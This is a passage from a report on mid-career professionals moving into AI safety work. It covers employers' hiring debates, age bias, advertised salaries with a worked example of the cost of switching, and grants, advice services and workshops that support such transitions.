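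Employers can also confuse context with commitment. One of Marais's readers gave his own job outside AI as an example. He understands the product, why the company is building it and who has a stake in it, but he doesn't think it is very good and would leave for a better offer. A nurse who has just read about the dangers of AI and wants to spend the rest of her career on them has more commitment but less context, and an interview that tests vocabulary would favour him over her.

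### Competence first or mission first

Employers in the first study disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to the mission first, because employees can learn about the field on the job, but making someone care is much harder. Others put professional skill first. They thought anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain prospects had already shown enough commitment, and that further screening would drive away good people.

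The competence-first argument depends mainly on the belief that a senior professional can pick up enough context in weeks, whereas good management judgement takes years to develop. If so, an organisation should hire the person with the judgement and let them learn the rest. One employer hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more effective.

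*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* adds that the best candidates never apply. Good senior managers have little time for long books and six-week courses. Recruiters and acquaintances usually approach them about new jobs, so they are unlikely to apply alongside 200 other people. They often move into unfamiliar areas and learn quickly. The post therefore recommends that organisations seek them out, check their ethics and enthusiasm, and teach them about the field after they start. It acknowledges that this would be unfair to people who have spent years preparing, but gives priority to getting the work done.

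A fieldbuilder who had run a small national AI safety group was sceptical that weeks would be enough without extensive individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provides. People in the field hold very different views about how AI will develop and what would help. A newcomer can reduce these views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. He said he had made that mistake himself.

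He also pointed out that an organisation that hires someone without a grasp of strategy has to limit how far that person can rise, which can be awkward. An accountant may be happy to remain an accountant, but a head of operations would normally expect to have a say in the organisation's direction and perhaps to run it one day. Another employer might assume from the person's experience in the field that they understood strategy, and give them a job they could not do.

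An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, made a similar point about grantmaking. Someone from quantitative finance or venture capital might have excellent skills for it, but would still need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches to reducing risk, and which other funders might support a project. Learning this can take much longer than learning the main concepts.

Mission-first employers sometimes even prefer someone young. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a choice between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors" and reports why one grantmaker usually chooses the junior. The grantmaker argued that commitment and initiative do not depend on age, and that a young person can learn the rest. The grantmaker also argued that experience of political advocacy is worth less than it seems, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked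 and often disagree about it.

The point about advocacy is good, but it also weakens the grantmaker's own case. If results in policy are too unclear to teach an advocate much in ten years, a young grantmaker will not learn much from them either. The grantmaker had also entered the profession early in their career, and might favour that route for that reason.

Hiring for commitment has its own drawbacks. In one organisation, people without a background in operations ran operations as if it were a research project, and others had to correct their work. Elsewhere, researchers became managers out of a sense of duty and used courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people. Organisations notice these drawbacks less than a bad outside hire because they build up gradually and nobody has to resign.

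The two sides disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Weeks may well be enough preparation for managing payroll or recruitment, but are unlikely to be enough for deciding which research an organisation should abandon. The successful newcomer in the first study worked on relations with outside institutions, where an outsider has an obvious advantage, so we can infer little from that case about how the same person would have done as chief executive. As a useful compromise, the participant with the most direct experience of hiring looked for operations staff who had worked in other nonprofits, since they already know about compliance, irregular funding and working towards something other than profit.

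Organisations can avoid part of the problem by hiring temporarily. A reader of gergo's post connects lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years of experience with organisations that need help on a particular policy. The lobbyists also bring contacts, and both sides can part afterwards without hard feelings. This works less well for a manager, who needs time to learn how the organisation runs before improving it.

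### Authority and habits after the hire

An experienced newcomer may have a much younger boss. A manager from a technology company who advised several effective altruism organisations found that almost everyone he spoke to was his age or younger. Many of them were the most experienced people in their organisations.

A 48-year-old commenter on *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* (Bar, 2025) suggested that older people might feel disrespected in a community that gives little weight to seniority. He said they might also worry about what friends and former colleagues would think of them for taking direction from "a bunch of kids". He compared this discomfort to that of a junior professor who finds himself at the graduate students' table.

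Loss of authority also has more practical effects. A manager with about nine years' experience, writing anonymously about effective altruism organisations in general, had often been approached about senior operations jobs. Some of the job descriptions amounted to doing whatever work the existing leaders disliked. One hiring manager said the new person would not take part in the biggest strategic decisions because they were not technical. The writer objected that their own reputation would suffer if the organisation failed, so they should have a say in how to prevent it.

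A critic replied that senior people from other settings often lack the context to judge such decisions. He valued their advice but had to assess it himself. The manager answered that this was a reason to include outsiders, since they could not learn the context while excluded from the discussions. Both arguments have merit, and an organisation could act on both by letting a new head of operations attend strategic discussions from the first week but waiting a year before giving them a vote.

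*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people who work on checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. It advises employers to offer a step up in title or responsibility, such as a larger budget or more staff. An employer who restricts an outsider's promotion does the opposite. Some people will accept a lower position for a cause they believe in, but people with better alternatives have less reason to.

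Many newcomers also find that familiar procedures do not exist. One joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to piece this together by contacting a chain of former employees. Another was used to judging success by revenue and product performance and had to help invent other measures. Experienced managers can be useful by creating the missing procedures. But even a good recruitment system will last after its builder leaves only if someone writes it down and the next person uses it.

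The working culture can be unfamiliar too. Organisations in the field expect staff to explain their reasoning and how sure they are of it, question ordinary practice, and weigh the pros and cons of everything. Colleagues may challenge a senior person's proposal as readily as an intern's. Someone from a hierarchical profession could mistake this normal behaviour for disrespect. One interviewee tried to bring in habits from outside the field, through informal training on managing people and standard procedures. The interviewee met considerable friction but still thought the effort worthwhile.

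Patrick Gruban of Successif discovered effective altruism at 40 and was 50 when he replied to gergo. He had to learn how younger people in the community communicate, which he found no harder than changing fields. It took him some time to realise that feeling uncomfortable as the only person in the room with a different view did not mean he was unwelcome. He found that people were open to his ideas if he was open to theirs.

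### Is there a bias against older applicants?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that many young people in effective altruism assume older ones are closed-minded, hard to work with and unable to learn. Gruban replied that he could not relate to this. Another older member, replying to Bar, said she had never felt judged for her age either, though she could imagine others seeing a crowd of people in their twenties and immediately deciding it was not for them.

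Their testimony shows that an older person can feel at home in the community, but it can't rule out bias, because people who had bad experiences are more likely to have left. A reader of Marais's post who attended an online session BlueDot held for generalists reported that many of those asking questions were convinced employers had discriminated against them because of their age. But when an organisation turns down 669 of 670 applicants, an older applicant can't tell whether age was a factor.

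The field is young, but perhaps less so than people think. Bar guessed that the average age at a large effective altruism conference in February 2025 was in the mid-twenties, but attendees who answered the feedback survey averaged 30. The median age in surveys of the whole movement rose from 27 in 2020 to 31 at the end of 2024. These figures cover people interested in any of the movement's causes, so the staff of AI safety organisations could be older or younger.

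gergo expects hiring managers for some senior jobs to choose a less experienced candidate with more context, so as not to risk arguing with an older colleague about which dangers matter most. The managers will assume that older people are harder to persuade. gergo does not present this as a complaint, and thinks the assumption is probably true on average, though it may be untrue of any particular applicant. But rejecting an individual because of an average for their age group is age bias, even if the average is correct. The assumption that former officials are too rigid is similar. A manager could find out whether a candidate is willing to change their mind by disagreeing with them in the interview.

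In a dispute under Marais's post, a hiring manager said he wanted a job title that would attract highly skilled generalists. He was reluctant to use "senior" because many people take it to mean "old", so it might deter talented young people and attract "untalented old people". When a reader asked whether he was unwilling to hire older staff, he said he was not, that he had over 20 years' experience himself, and that he only wanted a word for skill that did not also imply age. His explanation is plausible, but a 55-year-old applicant who read only his first remark could reasonably have concluded that he did not want older staff.

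Hiring methods can also unintentionally disadvantage older people. In his reply to Bar, Gruban said that work tests with tight time limits seemed to favour fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, which is typically higher in younger people. Crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and judgement, develops later and is harder to show in a two-hour exercise. Employers also look for signs of commitment such as volunteering and attending retreats, which are difficult for people caring for children. Gruban could be right that people treated him well, but the hiring process may still have favoured much younger applicants.

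### Data that could settle the disagreement

Mission-first employers predict that skilled outsiders will do routine work well but make poor decisions about what matters most. Competence-first employers predict that outsiders will soon catch up on context, while committed but inexperienced staff will make serious mistakes in managing people and money. Nobody has tested either prediction systematically.

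Organisations could record how much professional experience and context each new employee had on arrival. After one year and again after two, they would record how well the person had performed, whether they had gained more responsibility and whether they had stayed. The assessors should not know the person's background, because a manager who expects outsiders to struggle may judge their performance too harshly.

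This comparison would still favour outsiders if organisations had held them to a higher standard. An employer who accepts only one outsider in a hundred will probably get an exceptional one, who would do well even if context mattered a great deal. The successful newcomer in the first study may be an example. Employers could address this by giving the work test to a random sample of applicants with strong skills and little context whom they would normally reject at the first stage. If these applicants did as well as those who passed the first stage, that stage would be removing good people. A work test can't show how someone will handle strategy two years later, so employers would also need to hire some of them and follow their progress.

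The numbers would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of the other were doing well after two years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

people in each group. Few organisations in the field will hire 156 comparable people in a few years, so several would have to pool their records. They could use the same records to check for age bias, by comparing how older and younger applicants do on the same work test with and without a time limit.

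## Pay, savings and status: what the move costs

An experienced professional who is offered a job in AI safety still has to decide whether it pays enough. Salaries in the field now differ so much between employers that the move could halve one person's income and double another's. Many people also spend months without pay before they get an offer.

### What employers advertise

AI companies pay well, but some of their safety jobs are out of reach for newcomers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* is a senior post suited to someone with at least four years in AI safety and four in research engineering. An engineer from another field would have a better chance with Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which calls for significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research. Both companies offer shares on top of salary.

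Nonprofit pay varies more. METR, which measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. It is recruiting researchers (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*) and people who can investigate security incidents inside AI companies (*Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*). FAR.AI pays much less, but in its *Senior Research Engineer* listing it expressly welcomes software engineers who want to move into AI safety.

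RAND, an American policy research organisation, hires on renewable three-year terms. Its *Senior Research Lead* manages a portfolio of 15 to 30 people. Its *AI Policy Resident* (2026) post is for people with degrees in subjects such as law, economics or public policy who have already done some research on AI or other new technology.

The UK AI Security Institute sets pay for its technical staff separately. These include the engineers and scientists on its *Control Red Team*, who try to defeat the monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models. Managers and policy staff, such as its *Head of Strategy and Delivery* and *Strategy Lead*, are on ordinary civil service salaries.

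| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Senior safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic | Alignment engineer or scientist | $350,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| METR | Cyberforensics researcher | $402,048–$578,583 |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 |
| RAND | Senior research lead, AI security | $167,300–$261,400 |
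| RAND | AI policy resident | $110,900–$183,300 |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer or scientist | £65,000–£145,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Head of strategy and delivery | £69,675–£82,860 |
| AI Security Institute | Strategy lead | £54,415–£64,995 |

At $1.35 to the pound, the institute's top technical salary is about $196,000, which is less than METR's minimum for a researcher. The institute's lowest technical salary is £5 more than its highest salary for a strategy lead.

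Advertised pay ranges change quickly. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for the alignment post in January 2026 and $350,000 to $500,000 by March. At the end of June, a job board listed what looks like the same job, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), at a flat $350,000. Employers also don't publish what they actually pay, and METR says it might go well above its range for exceptional researchers.

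### Who gains and who loses

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $133,000 for software developers, $151,000 for lawyers, $122,000 for managers and $84,000 for college and university teachers. These medians cover all career stages, and senior staff at the richest employers earn far more. In November 2023 the law firm Cravath set associates' salaries, before bonuses, at $225,000 in the first year, rising to $435,000 for the most senior, and other large New York firms followed. A senior engineer at a large technology company might receive $400,000 a year in salary, bonus and shares.

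A useful comparison for British officials is the Northern Ireland Office, which in May 2026 advertised London posts at Grade 6, two steps below director, for £75,674 to £85,257. For managers, the nearest match is FAR.AI's *Senior Communications Manager* post, which offered $125,000 to $175,000.

| Present job | Present pay | Possible new post | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer, large technology company | $400,000 | FAR.AI senior research engineer | $150,000 to $250,000 less |
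| Most senior associate, large New York law firm | $435,000 | RAND policy resident | At least $251,700 less |
| US college or university teacher, median | $84,000 | RAND policy resident, lower level | $26,900 to $68,500 more |
| UK Grade 6 official, London | £75,674–£85,257 | AI Security Institute head of strategy | From £15,600 less to £7,200 more |
| US manager, median | $122,000 | FAR.AI senior communications manager | $3,000 to $53,000 more |

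People who take large pay cuts come from the best-paid parts of technology and law. A software developer on the median salary would get a rise at FAR.AI, and a lawyer on the median salary already earns within RAND's range. Academics with the right technical skills can gain a great deal, though computer science professors gain less because they usually earn much more than the median teacher. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) paid at most £51,241. An engineer who left that post for the lowest technical level at the AI Security Institute would earn at least 27% more.

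Most of these comparisons assume that the person can get the new job. The median manager would need a strong record in communications to get the FAR.AI post, and few Grade 6 officials could pass a machine-learning interview for the institute's higher-paid posts.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in the United States resigns from the $400,000 job, looks for work in AI safety for nine months and then takes a post at $180,000. To work out the cost, assume that:

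- the five years start on the day the engineer leaves;
- both salaries stay the same throughout, with no rises, layoffs or changes in share prices;
- the household spends $8,000 a month, including health insurance, and has no other income;
- the engineer keeps a further three months' spending in reserve, in case the search fails and an ordinary job has to be found;
- tax, inflation, pensions and interest on savings are ignored.

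The runway (the time a person can live without a salary) has to be 12 months, which takes 12 × $8,000 = $96,000 in savings. The engineer would have earned $2,000,000 over five years in the old job. After nine months without pay, 4.25 years at $180,000 bring in $765,000, so the loss is $1,235,000. For any period without pay of t years, followed by a new salary of S, the formula is

loss = 5 × $400,000 − (5 − t) × S.

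| What happens | Months without pay | Savings needed | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the $180,000 job before resigning | 0 | $24,000 (reserve only) | $1,100,000 |
| Finds it after 9 months | 9 | $96,000 | $1,235,000 |
| Finds it after 18 months | 18 | $168,000 | $1,370,000 |
| Gives up after 18 months, returns to a $400,000 job 3 months later | 21 | $168,000 | $700,000 |
| Gives up after 18 months, returns to a $300,000 job 3 months later | 21 | $168,000 | $1,025,000 |

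Doubling the search from 9 to 18 months adds 75% to the savings needed but only 11% to the five-year loss, most of which comes from the lower salary. The length of the search therefore matters mainly because the engineer may run out of money. With $50,000 saved, the engineer could search for little more than three months before using the reserve. Eighteen months is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since Moneer searched for about a year and the urban planning consultant for longer.

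In this example, an engineer who fails to move into AI safety loses less money than one who succeeds, because they go back to earning $400,000. But they have spent 21 months without getting the work they wanted, and they are worse off still if employers in their old profession hold the gap against them or if pay there has fallen.

If a grant covered all the household's spending for nine months, the household would need savings only for the reserve. But the grant would reduce the five-year loss by only $72,000, or about 6%. The choice of employer matters more. At $250,000, the bottom of METR's range for researchers, the five-year loss after a nine-month search would be $937,500.

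The example probably overstates the loss. Tax takes a larger share of a high salary, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller. The old job may also be less secure than it looks, now that AI systems write so much code. If the engineer's pay was going to fall to $300,000 anyway, the loss would be $735,000.

### Shares and pensions

Technology companies often award shares that employees receive gradually over about four years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Suppose $150,000 of the engineer's $400,000 package comes from a four-year award of $600,000. Leaving halfway through means giving up $300,000. The $400,000 a year already includes these shares, so losing them is not an additional cost. But if the share price has doubled since the award, the engineer was earning $550,000 a year and forfeits $600,000. Some people can keep tens of thousands of dollars by resigning a week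 after a batch of shares arrives instead of a week before.

Shares in a new employer may not replace those from the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic offer shares, but because both companies are private, staff may be unable to sell them when a mortgage payment is due. Nonprofits have no shares to offer, though some make up for it with other benefits. METR matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary, which would be worth up to $20,000 a year to someone earning $250,000.

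The AI Security Institute contributes 28.97% of technical staff's base salary to a civil service pension, and nothing on the "technical allowance" that makes up the rest of their pay. At its highest level, the salary is £145,000 but the base is £74,605, so the contribution is about £21,600 instead of the £42,000 an applicant might expect. The level below has the same base, so promotion to the top level does not increase the contribution. An earlier advertisement from the institute, *Research Engineer, AISI*, listed a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which counts the allowance as well. Applicants may want to ask which calculation applies to them.

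### Health insurance, visas and moving house

Americans who leave a job usually lose their employer's health insurance. They can generally keep the same plan for up to 18 months if they pay the whole premium plus a 2% fee. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025 according to KFF, a health policy research organisation, so keeping it would cost about $2,300 a month. In the example, health insurance would take more than a quarter of the household's spending, and an engineer who gave up after 18 months would lose this cover before finding an ordinary job. A British engineer can rely on the National Health Service between jobs.

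Some immigrants cannot spend nine months searching for a job. A person who lives in the United States on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has only 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or change status. METR can sponsor these visas outside the annual limit, because some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from it. However, someone who later moves from an exempt employer to an ordinary company normally has to compete for a place under the limit, which can make it harder to return to industry.

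Anthropic sponsors visas and employs an immigration lawyer, but warns that it cannot secure a visa for every role or candidate. FAR.AI also hires remote workers in most countries if their working hours overlap with those of Berkeley colleagues by two hours a day. Working remotely avoids the need for a visa and the cost of moving.

Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to join from abroad. It may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality, but in April it told applicants for an engineering job that it could not sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. The institute also warns that the highest level of security vetting usually requires at least ten years' residence in the UK. Its head of strategy and delivery must be willing to apply for that level, so a manager who has lived in London for five years may be unable to take the post.

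Relocation payments cover only part of the cost of a move. OpenAI helps eligible staff relocate, and METR offers a stipend to people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither replaces a job that a partner gives up to move, and rent in the Bay Area may use up much of a higher salary.

Parents can lose smaller benefits without noticing. In Britain, people who joined the institute this year from another employer, including another government department, lost any childcare vouchers they had. The voucher scheme closed to new entrants in 2018, so they cannot rejoin. Other help is available but may be worth less to them. A long hiring process also uses up holiday. FAR.AI normally asks candidates to do a paid work trial of one to two weeks, though it may find another test for those who cannot take the time off.

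### Rank and the way back

The institute expects new entrants to start at the bottom of their pay band, and it may offer a lower grade to those who narrowly miss the standard. A manager with 20 years' experience could therefore start as head of strategy on £69,675 and earn less than a colleague with less experience.

Civil servants have unusually good protection if the move goes wrong. They can join the institute on loan and agree beforehand what grade they will return to, if their department approves before they apply. An official who arranges this risks little more than missing a promotion in their old department. A professor on leave has similar protection, but few engineers, lawyers or managers do. Someone who joins RAND for three years may have to look for work again at the end.

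How hard it is to return depends on the profession and on the work done while away. A litigator can keep a licence to practise but may lose clients to other lawyers. An engineer who spends three years running machine-learning experiments may come back with more valuable skills, while one who spends them recruiting for a nonprofit may fall behind. Nobody has tracked enough of these people to say how much pay they lose, so the $300,000 in the example is an assumption.

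### Do people accept less for work they value?

Economists have found that many workers will take lower pay for a job they consider worthwhile, although they disagree about how much. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared job offers that biologists with doctorates had received from different employers. Firms that let scientists publish and follow their own interests offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less. He compared offers made to the same person, so the difference was not caused by weaker scientists choosing the more academic firms.

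For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano told a random selection of people bidding for short online jobs about the employer's social responsibility. They asked for 12% less than the other bidders on one website and 44% less on another. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List advertised data-entry work. Describing the work as socially useful attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36%.

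The engineer in the example takes a 55% pay cut for years, which is larger than any of these effects. A person who accepts $10 less for an afternoon's work has not shown that they would give up $220,000 a year. The biologists are a better comparison, but they also benefited personally, since publications help a scientist's career. These studies make it believable that a committed engineer would accept perhaps 20% less pay, but they give little reason to expect many to accept a cut of more than half.

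### Does low pay select for commitment?

Some people in the field think the pay cut usefully keeps out candidates who don't care about the mission, while others think it mostly keeps out people with families. Both views appear in the discussion of *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, which recommends inviting people with outstanding records to short workshops and then helping them change career. According to the proposal, it is unreasonable to expect established professionals to resign and "take a massive pay cut" for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end.

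A commenter was sceptical about removing every obstacle, because obstacles might select for people who are really committed, whom workshop organisers would struggle to identify beforehand. They then conceded that family obligations would stop some people however much they cared, but still thought that filters for commitment were underrated.

A sacrifice is good evidence of commitment only if uncommitted people would find it harder to make. Suppose one engineer has $2 million in savings and no children, and another supports two children and a parent. The first could take a $180,000 job out of mild curiosity, while the second might be unable to pay the mortgage on that salary despite caring far more about AI safety. Whether they accept the job would then depend more on their finances than on their motives, so an employer couldn't use it to judge which of them is more committed.

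At least three of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had left stable, well-paid jobs while responsible for their families, so dependants do not always prevent the move. Three others could afford the transition themselves but knew people who were attempting it and could not. Three interviewees had won transition grants or paid fellowships. The interviews cannot show how many people never tried because of the money.

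Low pay is also an uneven test of commitment for an employer to rely on. An engineer who earns $400,000 would normally have to give up at least $150,000 a year to join FAR.AI, but a university teacher might get a pay rise.

Experiments in other fields have produced different results on whether higher pay attracts the wrong people. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied recruitment for a Mexican government programme that advertised either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, chosen at random for each place. The higher wage attracted more able applicants, and they were no less motivated by public service. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno found that when advertisements for village health workers in Uganda suggested higher earnings, people with a strong wish to help others were less likely to apply.

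The Ugandan job was new, and Deserranno concluded that people used the pay to judge what sort of work it was. This is probably less of a problem for an AI safety nonprofit whose purpose is already clear to applicants, but it could be one for a well-paid safety job at an AI company, where some applicants may care more about the shares than about safety.

A better argument for modest salaries is that they save money. A nonprofit with $2 million a year for salaries can employ 11 people at $180,000 but only five at $400,000. If the 11 are nearly as good, it should hire them. METR has evidently decided that it needs people who could work at the AI companies and must pay accordingly. It would gain little from saving $200,000 on an investigator if that person missed the cause of a serious incident.

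Committed people can still make a sacrifice at employers that pay well, by donating some of what they earn. Anthropic matches some donations of shares, and OpenAI offers to match gifts to charity. An engineer without dependants can give away half their income, while a colleague with three children does the same job and keeps theirs.

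## Grants and programmes for experienced people, and their results

A grant can reduce the savings someone needs to move into AI safety. Funders have paid experienced people to retrain since at least 2018, and other organisations advise them, match them with employers or invite them to short events. People can find out fairly easily how to apply for this help, but it is much harder to learn how often it works.

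### MIRI's retraining stipends

In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a retraining project. MIRI planned to give programmers and other technical people stipends and guidance for three to six months each, so they could leave their jobs and work on AI safety full-time. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher and former PayPal software engineer, chose the recipients. MIRI took no formal applications, though anyone interested could email Shlegeris, and it had made two grants by September (MIRI 2018).

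Shlegeris later reported on a forum that three people, all of whom he had met while recruiting for MIRI, had received stipends. Two had finished, and both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning (training by reward). One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist who still hoped to work on safety.

Two recipients, one of whom succeeded, are too few to judge the scheme by, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. MIRI had also met the recipients through its own hiring, so they were more likely than most programmers to find a safety job without a stipend. Still, the recipient who did not get a safety job found work in a related field, so the attempt probably did little harm to their career.

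### The two main grant schemes today

Open Philanthropy started a scheme for individuals in 2020, originally to pay for graduate study. It later opened the scheme explicitly to people further into their careers and dropped the name "early-career funding program", but still expected degrees to account for a large share of the grants.

Under its new name, Coefficient Giving also funds unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and time to explore options. It would consider funding a management consultant for three months to look for a suitable role, or a senior machine-learning engineer for six months of study. A professor in a technical field can apply for a one-year sabbatical to explore AI safety research or governance.

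The application consists of two statements of up to 250 words, a half-page budget, a CV and any university transcripts. Coefficient Giving wants evidence that applicants have thought critically about how their plan would lead to useful work, even if the plan may fail. It also looks for cases where its money would make a difference, so it may turn down a promising person who has equivalent support from elsewhere. Experienced professionals are more likely than students to have savings, which the criteria do not mention, so applicants may want to ask whether savings count against them.

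BlueDot Impact, best known for its courses, runs the other main scheme, *Career Transition Grants*, for people ready to work full-time on a move into AI safety or biosecurity. Applicants do not need to have taken a BlueDot course or chosen a particular role, but they must show that they have already started, for example by doing research, writing or organising. This favours people with free time outside work, although BlueDot also considers achievements in an applicant's current profession.

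BlueDot first checks whether another kind of grant would suit the applicant better. For promising applications, it may then read a work sample, consult an expert or contact a referee. It interviews some applicants before deciding. Recipients send weekly updates, discuss their progress with a BlueDot contact and write a final report. Anyone who finds a full-time job returns the unspent money.

| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact |
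|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | No limits stated | $20,000–$200,000 |
| Master's degrees and doctorates | Yes | Generally not |
| Part-time plans | Has funded at least one | No |
| Countries | Any | Cannot pay people in 23 countries, including India and China |
| Target time for a decision | Six weeks | About two weeks |
| Total awarded | $6.7 million in 2022–2024 | $5.3 million across 84 grants |

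BlueDot's average grant is therefore about $63,000 ($5,300,000 ÷ 84). A few large awards may have raised the average, so the typical recipient may get less. For the engineer whose household spends $8,000 a month, the average grant would last just under eight months and the maximum just over two years. Souly probably could not have used the scheme, because she needed money for a master's degree.

People who are not ready to leave their jobs can apply for a smaller sum. BlueDot's *Grants* lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for running a project or testing an idea. BlueDot has made 1,359 of these grants, totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200 each. A grant that size would not support a family, but it could pay for a trial project that shows someone whether they like the work.

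The two schemes are not fully independent. Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot, and gave it almost $5 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024*. In May 2026 the two organisations began jointly assessing applications to Coefficient Giving's scheme, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions. They expected to do this for several weeks. Someone rejected by both schemes may therefore have been assessed by the same reviewers both times.

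The odds of getting a grant are also hard to estimate. Open Philanthropy published the total for 2022 to 2024, $6,725,013, but not the number of grants. If the average grant was as large as BlueDot's, there were about 107, but the true number could be very different if many grants paid for short courses or a few paid for expensive degrees. BlueDot gives the number of grants but not the number of applicants. Funders have good reason to protect the privacy of the people they support, some of whom may not have told their employers, but they could publish an acceptance rate and the share of grants that go to people with more than five years' experience without identifying anyone.

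### Advice and matching

Successif, where Moneer now works, gives free advice and reports more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. These figures do not measure how many clients found a job. Its advisers warn that applicants often spend too long studying because it feels safer than applying for jobs and meeting people. One client set monthly targets for rejections, such as five declined applications and five unanswered messages, which may help people persist.

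High Impact Professionals helps experienced people move into work on any cause favoured by effective altruists, including global health. Its main programme is a free six-week online course in which small groups plan their next steps together. It also runs a directory of over 4,500 professionals, which more than 290 organisations can search for candidates. In 2025 it had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers.

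Consultants for Impact does similar work for consultants, supporting more than 1,500 of them with careers advice, referrals to employers and retreats, according to Idealist's *Consultants for Impact*. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $318,000 for it to pilot a career transition fellowship. Longterm Wiki's entry on the grant, *Consultants for Impact — Career Transition Fellowship*, gives the pilot's purpose but no results.

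In a newer project, Bryan Sukidi of Kairos is building Talent Commons, a directory where training programmes and employers would share what they learn about applicants who consent. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes an early pilot with MATS, Constellation and Kairos. Like a shared hiring test, the directory could spare runners-up from starting again with each employer. But one unfavourable assessment could count against a person across the field, so people would need a way to see and correct their records.

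Funders have started to put more money into career services of this kind. When Coefficient Giving first invited proposals from them, it estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and received 474. It awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations and gave particular attention to mid-career and senior people. Only part of this money will help AI safety, because the grants also cover causes such as animal welfare, climate change and, most of all, global health.

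Coefficient Giving estimates that most of these grants will produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. It calls the estimates early and uncertain, and found that applicants differed widely in how they monitored their results. The return depends on how many people would have changed career without help, so poor monitoring could make the estimate wrong by a large factor.

### Workshops lasting a few days

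People can learn about AI safety at a weekend event without leaving their jobs. Lateral Workshop, planned for 11 to 13 September 2026 in Berkeley, offered experienced professionals talks, small-group discussions and meetings with people working in the field. The organisers promised to pay for travel, food and accommodation and to stay in touch with participants afterwards. They also planned to explain transition grants and typical salaries, since few newcomers know how much to expect from either.

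Its organisers argue that rejections in AI safety are correlated, because employers look for similar signs that a candidate belongs. If so, someone rejected by ten organisations has a worse chance at the eleventh than the average candidate, and sending more applications will help less than it would in a larger field. A workshop that teaches what those employers look for might improve all of that person's later applications.

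More than 700 people applied to the workshop, and the organisers enlarged it but still had to reject most of them. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob Brinton told the rejected applicants that the organisers had interviewed nearly everyone who could explain the field's priorities clearly. Most of the weaker applications came from people who had not absorbed these priorities. The organisers had named this difficulty as a barrier that the workshop should help people overcome, so they turned away many of those who most needed that help. They may have been right, since the workshop lasted only three days and people who already knew the basics could spend that time discussing jobs, but the others still had to learn the basics elsewhere.

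Praxis invited its participants instead of taking applications. Its organisers searched the results of debating competitions and invited 40 of the best debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions, to a weekend in August. Guests did not need to be interested in AI safety already. They read some material beforehand, then heard speakers from AI companies, research groups and funders. The organisers have since helped interested participants apply for jobs and programmes.

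BlueDot tried a longer format, the four-day *Context Week*, at the end of August. The 24 participants, some of them already in the field, read primary sources, compared strategies, debated positions the organisers assigned to them, and drafted memos about their own career options. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has launched the *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, a series of meet-ups and working sessions for mid-career professionals, who can attend without taking time off from a weekday job.

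It is too early to expect many results from the summer's events, since finding a job in the field often takes longer than three months.

### Fellowships and the experienced applicant

Most fellowships train researchers, and the best-known ones have a good record of placing them. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site compiled by software, 78% of people who went through MATS work in alignment, and Anthropic has hired more than 40% of its fellows full-time. Both figures need checking against the programmes' own records. They also combine new graduates with people who have worked for ten years, so an experienced applicant cannot tell how many people like them got in or what happened to those people afterwards.

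MATS takes some people with a previous career, including the software engineer Bailey. ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches technical skills quickly, so it could suit an engineer who lacks machine-learning experience. BlueDot Impact says the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists, is aimed at people early in their careers. But its residents organised Lateral Workshop and Praxis, which provided much of this summer's help for mid-career people.

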